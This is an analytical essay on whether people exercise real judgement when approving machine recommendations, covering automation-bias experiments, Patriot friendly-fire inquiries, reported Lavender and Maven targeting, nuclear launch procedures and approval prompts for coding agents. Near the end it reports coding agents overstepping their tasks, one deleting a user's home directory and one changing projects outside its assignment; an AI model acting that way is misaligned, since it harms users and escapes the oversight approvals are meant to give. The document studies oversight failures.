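Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

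### Giving up a correct answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people readily abandoned correct judgements. In their first experiment, the researchers reminded 135 participants that mistakes could kill children, then had each play 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round, the participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant could then keep or change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

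The robot's advice was random, though the participants didn't know this. Its script included a warning that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. Participants kept their answers 98.8 per cent of the time when the robot agreed with them, and changed them 58.3 per cent of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, not much better than chance.

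They still exercised some judgement. If they had changed 58 per cent of their answers regardless of which were right, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. They did better than this because they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. They were also more reluctant to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". A second experiment used on-screen robots that varied in how human they looked. Participants again changed their answers in most cases where the robot disagreed with them, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

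Future US Army officers were much harder to sway in an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. The experiment reused a task from Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants see an aircraft and have 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail whether it belongs to their own side or the enemy. They then receive advice, which is right or wrong at random, and can keep or change their answer. The researchers vary whether the advice comes from an algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they describe the source as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained.

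In the nine-country survey, people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot. Kahn and colleagues compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners become overconfident after learning a little about a subject. They then compared their cadets with the 702 survey respondents aged 25 or under who had been to university.

The comparison covers only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. In rounds where the adviser was an algorithm, the public followed wrong advice 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. These figures are low partly because they include rounds with correct advice, which made up about half of the total. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, based on the researchers' statistical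 model, which adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

These rates would be higher if they counted only disagreements, as Holbrook's 58 per cent does, because some of the wrong advice went to people who had already made the same mistake and so had no correct answer to give up. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that cadets gave in about a tenth of the time when the algorithm wrongly contradicted them. For the public, the figure was probably between a fifth and a third.

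Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the difference to training. This may be right, but the researchers did not assign some cadets to training and others to none. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much, because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but they accept that they cannot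 prove training was the cause.

The cadets also responded to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had been tested extensively, but in only 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was described as an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to them. Among the young graduates in the public sample, neither the description of the testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference.

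A sensible confirmer would trust a system more if it had been tested more. But the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, whichever description came with it, so the cadets were relying on a claim that had no bearing on whether the advice was right. They were like the housing officer with the surveyor's report. Their response was reasonable, but it would protect people on the ground only if somebody had made sure the claim was true.

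### Refusing the machine

The largest military study found more reluctance than deference. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross closely replicated a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants in simulated decisions would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers left open which source participants would trust more.

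The participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to do a lot of harm to civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. According to Shereshevsky, the difference between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, states only that explanations reduced the aversion.

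These participants were much more like the people who confirm real strikes than Holbrook's were, and there were far more of them. Their answers count against the idea that soldiers approve strikes simply because a computer recommended them. Shereshevsky reports the direction of the effects but not their size, and he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

But a preference for human sources doesn't show that anyone examined the targets carefully. If soldiers approved 90 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 80 per cent of identical strikes based on a machine's, they would show algorithm aversion while still approving most strikes of both kinds. They might also have good reasons for the preference, because a commander can question a human analyst about a report and hold him to account if it is careless.

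The result about explanations is similarly ambiguous. Participants who received more detail became about as willing to act on the machine's information as on a human's. The researchers say that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That would be an improvement if the detail helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but if it only reassured them, they would approve more mistaken strikes as well as more justified ones. Green's review of oversight policies cited studies in which explanations had the second effect. To tell which happened here, researchers would have to give soldiers wrong recommendations with plausible explanations and see how many they caught.

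The West Point experiment's figures are hard to interpret, though they appear to offer stronger evidence of aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected an algorithm's correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and that rejecting good advice was far more common than following bad advice. However, they count a person as following advice only if she changed her answer to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received the same answer from the algorithm therefore seems to count as having rejected its advice, because she had no reason to change her answer.

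The arithmetic supports this reading. Only about half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 44 per cent of all rounds would mean rejecting it almost nine times out of ten. For that to reflect real disagreement, the cadets must have been wrong in most of the easier rounds, yet they had scored 77 per cent in practice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from the cadets' confidence in their first answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often cadets turned down help they needed, though it does provide good evidence that they seldom followed wrong advice.

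### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between West Point and Holbrook's experiment is probably because only the cadets could check the advice. They could compare the aircraft with a guide to its features. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had flashed past, and looking longer at the picture couldn't show it to them again. They mostly gave up answers they already doubted. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 49 in the answers they later changed and 66 in those they kept despite the robot's disagreement. They were no more confident after switching to the robot's answer, averaging 48.

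In contrast, an Australian team found that AI labels made no significant difference, for better or worse, to people's decisions about whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes their 2024 experiments. Participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes with or without labels from Athena AI, a commercial "vision AI" system that detects and tracks things on a screen and labels them, for example as a vehicle or a person. The researchers think the labels had no significant effect because the scenes were fairly simple and people trusted their own eyes.

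They warn in an article for the Australian Army Research Centre that it would be hasty to expect no effect on a real battlefield. Labelling also differs from recommending. A label that says "vehicle" tells soldiers something they can probably see, whereas the summary told the officer that a particular vehicle was a launcher, which she couldn't see for herself. The Australian result is therefore a poor guide to her case, though it suggests that people can ignore a machine when they have a good view of the scene.

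But people who can't check don't always defer. The Israeli participants had to rely on intelligence from others, and were more cautious when it came from a machine. This may be partly because they were deciding whether to approve a strike, so refusing was a natural response to doubt. Holbrook's participants first had to choose between "enemy" and "civilian", with no option to say they didn't know. The prospect of civilian deaths may matter too. It made the Israeli participants more wary of the machine, and it might explain why Holbrook's were slower to change an answer of "civilian".

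Time pressure explains less of the deference than we might expect. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked once the image had reappeared, while the cadets had only seconds, yet the cadets deferred far less. Haste could still be harmful, but none of these studies compared 30 seconds with, say, half an hour on the same decision, the comparison that would matter most for the officer.

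The military participants were harder to sway than the civilians, but they also had different tasks, so we can't conclude that soldiers resist machines and civilians don't. Only the West Point comparison gave cadets and civilians the same task, and cadets in their early twenties are not experienced targeting officers. People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to their behaviour. The cadets and the public behaved differently, although their average trust scores were almost the same (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). We therefore can't predict how a confirmer will act from studies of attitudes such as *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which examines what shapes US service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions.

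The order of events also matters. Holbrook's participants and the cadets both had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, so they had their own answer to defend. The officer saw the machine's conclusion first and had no view of the vehicle to test it against. If Wood is right that an early recommendation influences all of a person's later thinking, the low rates at West Point may understate how often people defer when they only confirm. But committing first is clearly not enough to prevent deference, because Holbrook's participants did so and still usually deferred.

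The officer's summary also gave no estimate of civilian harm, the factor that made the Israeli participants most wary. They might well have refused the same strike if the screen had shown a high estimate. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the officer was unusually careless, and they give some reason to think that more information would have changed her answer.

### Confirming many real targets a day

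None of these experiments resembles a working day with a targeting system. Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions, and the cadets made 10 in a survey that took most of them about 12 minutes. A person who does the same job for weeks may become more skilled or less attentive, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show which.

The advice was also wrong far more often than a usable system's would be. Half of it was wrong at West Point, and Holbrook's robot was no better than chance. If a system is right 99 times in 100, the confirmer has to stay alert for a mistake she rarely sees. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when their software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system could therefore make fewer wrong proposals while leaving people less likely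 to catch those that remain.

Nothing happened to participants who refused, either. In a real war, a soldier who turns down a strike may fear that the launcher will fire on her own side, or that her commander will ask why she approves so few. Either fear could make her more willing to approve a strike than in a simulation. But knowing that real people will die might make her more careful. We can't learn from the experiments which influence is stronger. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures might require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In that case the fault would lie with senior officers, and a test of individual judgement would not detect it.

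They also point out that their test covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on a machine's bad advice. It didn't cover failing to act because a machine had raised no alarm. A confirmer is especially exposed to this second kind, because she may never think to ask about something the system hasn't flagged.

People who confirm strikes may judge as well as ever and still approve many more mistaken ones if they have many more strikes to judge. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 180 times as many. If soldiers approved the same share of both, and the same share of those approvals were mistakes, they would also approve more than 180 times as many mistaken strikes. Even if they were somewhat more suspicious of the system than of human analysts, they could still approve far more strikes based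 on its output.

Shereshevsky is mainly concerned about strikes that are not mistakes. In work with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, he points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them. Armies have often held back, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find or attack everything the law allowed. A system that keeps supplying targets removes this last limit, so destruction could increase greatly without anyone breaking the law. He presents this argument as theoretical and says it needs testing. If he is right, careful confirmation would not solve the problem, because a soldier who checks whether one vehicle is a lawful target doesn't decide whether her army should attack 50 that day.

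## Confirmation of weapons release in practice

Armies rarely publish what the person approving a strike could see and do. They are most open about accidents that killed people on their own side, so some of the best records concern the Patriot, a US air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which is a confirmation. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned this from one of the engineers. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, where targets are much easier to misidentify.

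### One minute to identify a Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar sets, coming straight towards them. Their equipment sent the signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator.

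The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. Several limited what the crew could know. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the programmers had based them on the many types worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

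The lack of a reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery crew could not try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because their battery did not have it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area.

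The crew had twice as long as the officer in the invented case, and they did make a check. But the symbol and the silence could each have had an innocent explanation, and the crew had no third source of evidence. Waiting would have been most useful, since the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed them. The Army had also trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

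Neither country blamed the crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence, because the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

This is a counterexample to the idea that institutions always blame the nearest operator. But Central Command did not charge or discipline anyone else either, even though the inquiry had traced the deaths to rules, software, training and planning that different people were responsible for.

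### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders in effect added a confirmation step before firing. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to be prepared to fire, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

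Central Command concluded instead that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The operators became "increasingly confident" as their reports seemed to confirm one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain why all three had made the same mistake. If a common cause such as interference or faulty classification software misled them, their agreement was little stronger evidence than a single report.

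The difference affects whether anyone authorised the shot. If Central Command's account is right, somebody meant to fire but was wrong about the target, much as the housing officer was wrong about the house. If Hawley's is right, the tactical director gave the decisive order without realising that it would fire anything. He therefore did not meet the condition that a person must intend to authorise the act, even though the commanders had created the step so that someone would decide. Hawley's account should be taken seriously because he led the Army's later study of the two incidents and his team read the inquiry documents. But he published it more than a decade later, and Central Command's summary contradicts it on what the order was.

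The official responses also differed. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and a clear case of hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command's investigators had found that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details.

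### How the crews learned to trust the system

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces both shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. Its developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not include the test results. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its users came to value "trusting the system without question". The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

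An Army briefing from the time supports part of this diagnosis. In the briefing, as quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the sky.

This kind of training was particularly dangerous in a war with so few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights. If Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. US crews actually engaged 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. A crew that knew these odds would have had good reason to question an alarm, but these crews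 had learned to expect alarms to be real.

Trusting the system also had benefits. The Board judged that Patriot had intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles, and none of the nine did any damage. In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There was often too little time to ask for permission before a ballistic missile arrived. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily for the coalition, Iraq fired no more missiles.

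For years, the Pentagon had required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials thought they had met the requirement if there was a "warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army has since taught crews to use the minute they have to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley still considered the training too short in 2017, and operators continued to make similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script.

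### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The evidence about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to find targets in Gaza, is much weaker because no official inquiry has published what its users saw. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to a copy of his article in the AI Incident Database, officers received sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

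Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces the best-known claim, from a source who said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to TRT World, Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers, one of whom said he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

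If these accounts are accurate, the check was almost entirely nominal. It would have caught cases where Lavender had marked a woman, but not those where it had wrongly identified a man as a militant. At 20 seconds each, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Giving the officer more time would have made little difference if he had still checked only that the target was male.

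Ynetnews adds that, according to the sources, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample put its accuracy at 90 per cent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The commanders who approved the system would then have accepted a known error rate before any officer looked at a name. This fits the view that the important decision comes before the final step, and makes it hard to place most of the responsibility on whoever did the 20-second check. The sources also described constant pressure to supply more targets, which would have made refusing harder.

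The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of this. The Washington Times (2024) quotes their statement that they use no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. They said information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. They described Lavender as a database, not a list of people whom soldiers were free to attack. But in an earlier statement, quoted in a second article in the AI Incident Database, the IDF had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

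The IDF and the six officers disagree less about the machine than their language suggests. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that their accounts are partly compatible, and that the main question is whether anyone properly vetted the targets after the machine first flagged them and before the strike. An army can order independent examinations that individual officers still skip, so the IDF's rules don't disprove what the six officers said. Their accounts also can't establish what everyone else did.

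Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) later found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. These flaws suggest that careful checks were necessary, but they don't show how long the checks took. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The claim of 20-second checks therefore remains an allegation, though a fairly credible one, since the officers who made it were describing their own conduct. According to Outlook India (2026), the IDF still maintains that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

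### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale during its war with Iran in 2026. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, the Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise targets. Palantir built Maven, which ran Anthropic's model Claude. By the commentary's calculation, the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours left about 86 seconds for each targeting decision.

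That figure would be the time available per strike if one person had made every decision, one after another, and nobody had prepared any of them beforehand. If 20 officers had shared the work around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per strike. We can infer from the total that the campaign was fast, but not how long anyone spent on a target.

An earlier figure is more informative about the individual operator. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that an operator using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The figure of 80 is a maximum from before the war, and signing off on a target may not be the last decision before a strike. But an operator working at that rate would have little more time than the officer in the invented case.

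Accounts of a strike that hit a school during the war stress that the intelligence was out of date and that people had validated the target. These accounts alone do not show that Maven proposed the school or that haste caused the mistake. If they are right, the people who validated the target were in much the same position as the housing officer with the surveyor's report. A person who carefully compares a target with an old database can still approve the wrong building. To catch the mistake, the validators would have needed a recent picture of the building, or at least the date someone had last looked at it.

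Soldiers make similar mistakes without machines. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a battle. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

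Ramos authorised the attack under any of the four views. He knew the ground, the people reporting to him and what he was ordering, so his case shows that a genuine authorisation can be a terrible mistake. He thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine decide in close combat.

The War on the Rocks commentary describes another difference between human and machine mistakes. After a US strike in Kabul in 2021 hit the wrong target, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, and recommend changes. If nobody can follow how a system chose a target, reviewers cannot do this, and the next person asked to confirm a target will not know what to look for.

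### A person chose the place in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Outlook India, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and AI on board then picked the exact target, believed to be propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, who found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage and software that appeared to recognise targets by sight. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

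Nobody seems to have confirmed the final target in this case. But if the reporting is right, that makes little difference to who authorised the strike. The operators had already chosen a petrol station, where propane tanks are an obvious target, and they would probably have approved the tanks if asked at the last minute. The commander whose weapon destroyed a converted ambulance could claim that the software attacked something outside the plan, but whoever sent this drone can hardly do so.

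It would have been different if the operators had sent the drone to a district and left it to find a target. They might then have had a military vehicle in mind and not known about the petrol station. How much a person authorises by choosing a place depends on how large the place is and what is in it.

Ukraine describes a different division of labour for its new interceptor drones, which attack incoming Russian drones. Its defence ministry says an operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor does most of the rest. Because the operator chooses a specific target, and that target is an uncrewed aircraft, the software is much less likely to kill someone the operator never considered.

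### Nuclear release

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because both a mistaken launch and a mistaken refusal could lead to millions of deaths. Nuclear-armed governments have built elaborate confirmation procedures, but most of these do not check whether the launch is right.

Under the American two-person rule, nobody may launch a nuclear weapon alone. Two officers in an underground control centre must each verify that a launch order is authentic and then turn their keys together. This protects well against an officer who has gone mad or misread a message. But the officers do not decide whether the attack is justified, since only the president can authorise it. They are closer to the guard with the key to the demolition site than to the housing officer who signs the order. For a similar reason, having a second person confirm the officer's strike would do little good if both saw the same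 line of text.

The best-known refusal happened at an earlier stage. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards several more. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the Soviet military had shot down an airliner three weeks before, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation.

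Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles.

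Petrov's case shows that a person can exercise judgement about a machine's alarm with only minutes to decide. He had an independent idea of what a real attack would look like, which the Patriot crew lacked. But he wasn't confirming a launch, and if he had reported an attack, other people would still have had to decide what to do. His case is also limited evidence, because he was one officer and we remember him because he was right. If the missiles had been real, his report of a false alarm would have used up some of the little time his leaders had.

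In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and did not legally bind either country, and Biden left office two months later. According to Outlook India, China's defence ministry took a similar position on military AI in general in March 2026, saying that weapons must remain under human control.

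The statement rules out a machine that launches by itself. It does much less to address the danger Petrov faced, because a leader who ordered a launch solely on a computer's report of an attack would still have made the decision. To address that danger, governments would also have to protect the human judgement that goes into the warning.

### The rules that states are discussing

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on basic elements for a possible instrument, covering how to define the weapons and what human judgement and control they require. The group did not decide whether these elements would become binding.

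The treaty's review conference took up that question in November and, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews, gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. It did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

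The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. Some governments think existing law and national safeguards are enough. India, for example, has opposed a blanket ban on military AI and prefers rules on the use and effects of such weapons.

Any instrument of this kind may exclude most of the confirmations described above. Lavender and Maven recommend targets and leave the attack to people, so they don't count as autonomous weapons on the usual definition. As with the Pentagon's directive, a state might even exempt a weapon by adding an "approve" button, unless the rules on human judgement also specify what the person pressing it must know. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would be easier to cover, although its operators may have had more control over what it hit than someone confirming a strike in a hurry often does.

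In Britain, the debate is about whether to loosen the requirement that people choose targets. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully carry out a strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that Western armed forces can't keep this kind of review in its present form and also use AI at full speed. It therefore recommends that allied governments decide now which judgements must remain human, and use AI to improve the review as well as to find targets. For example, one system might propose a strike while another looked for legal, ethical and strategic reasons against it.

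A second system could help a confirmer by giving her something to compare with the first recommendation. It would help less if both systems used the same outdated record or misleading sensor, as may have happened when several Patriot units agreed about the F/A-18. In one example, neither system could settle whether to strike. A commander responsible for many deaths is about to leave a compound, and a lawful strike would kill him but almost certainly wreck secret ceasefire talks. If Britain let machines choose more of the targets, somebody would still have to know about the talks and have time to stop the strike.

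## Do people exercise judgement when they approve the actions of software agents?

The engineer in the invented case approved sixty commands in one session, which is ordinary for someone using a coding agent, a software agent that writes and runs programs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day when they answer approval requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. These decisions are easier to study than decisions about strikes, because software can log every answer and researchers can plant a test request without endangering anyone.

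### What the person sees

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out its requests, such as reading a file or running a command. If that kind of action needs permission, the program stops and shows the request to the user. If the user says yes, the program runs the action and returns the result to the model, which produces its next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

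*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reproduces an approval request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had told Codex to replace one word with another in a file. The request showed a long line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. To answer sensibly, the user had to recognise his own instruction in code he had not written. According to the paper, commercial products usually show a raw command on a single line when they ask for approval. Some ask only "Allow this action?" and give no details.

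Even when a command is short, a user may not be able to tell what it will do. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that symbol also stands for the user's home directory, and the command deleted the whole directory. A user who expected the agent to delete that file could have read the command and still approved it.

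A user can read a script like setup.py before approving it, but each check uses up some of the time the agent saves.

### A single yes, a standing permission and a plan

A user who is tired of requests can usually tell the software to stop asking about a kind of command, for the rest of the session or permanently, which gives the agent a standing permission. With some agents she can also approve a plan, a description of the whole job that the agent writes before it starts. Only approving an individual request confirms a specific act. Standing permissions and approved plans are attempts to authorise acts in advance, although a plan at least describes the steps it covers.

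Standing permissions are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a request for approval. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which the company considers practically the same. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all requests switched off.

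These rules permit much more than people intend when they make them. A developer who lets an agent run Python so that it can test her code has not agreed to let it run a Python program that erases her files. The same problem arose with the armoured ambulance, where the act fitted the wording of the order but not its purpose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said he had asked an agent to change one project but had given it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too.

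Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants. People may click yes because they are tired or have a deadline. If the software then turns sixty hurried answers into a rule, the user will have authorised a class of acts without considering it.

People who can decide in advance what a software agent may do often put off the decision until the agent asks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 people without software backgrounds to set four rules for a simulated assistant, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "never" or "ask", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked permission for actions that went beyond its task, they approved 133 of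 199 requests.

### Whether a high approval rate proves inattention

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex.

People may be approving agents' actions without exercising judgement, but a high approval rate alone can't establish that, just as a count of refused strikes couldn't, because most requests are harmless. If the engineer had studied every command carefully, he would still have approved 59 out of 60, or about 98 per cent.

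Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. That is plausible, since a plan arrives once, before the work begins, and a reader can follow it without decoding a script. But people often reject a plan to ask for a better one. A ten-step plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, so someone could give both the same attention and still reject far more plans. The figure does show that these users don't approve everything an agent proposes.

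Changes over time are a little more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared early and later decisions by people who review the code that agents submit to open-source projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than the possibility that reviewers had correctly learned to trust the agents' work, because the reviewers also wrote fewer comments and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Their explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require knowing whether the additional approvals were mistakes.

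### A dangerous command in place of an ordinary one

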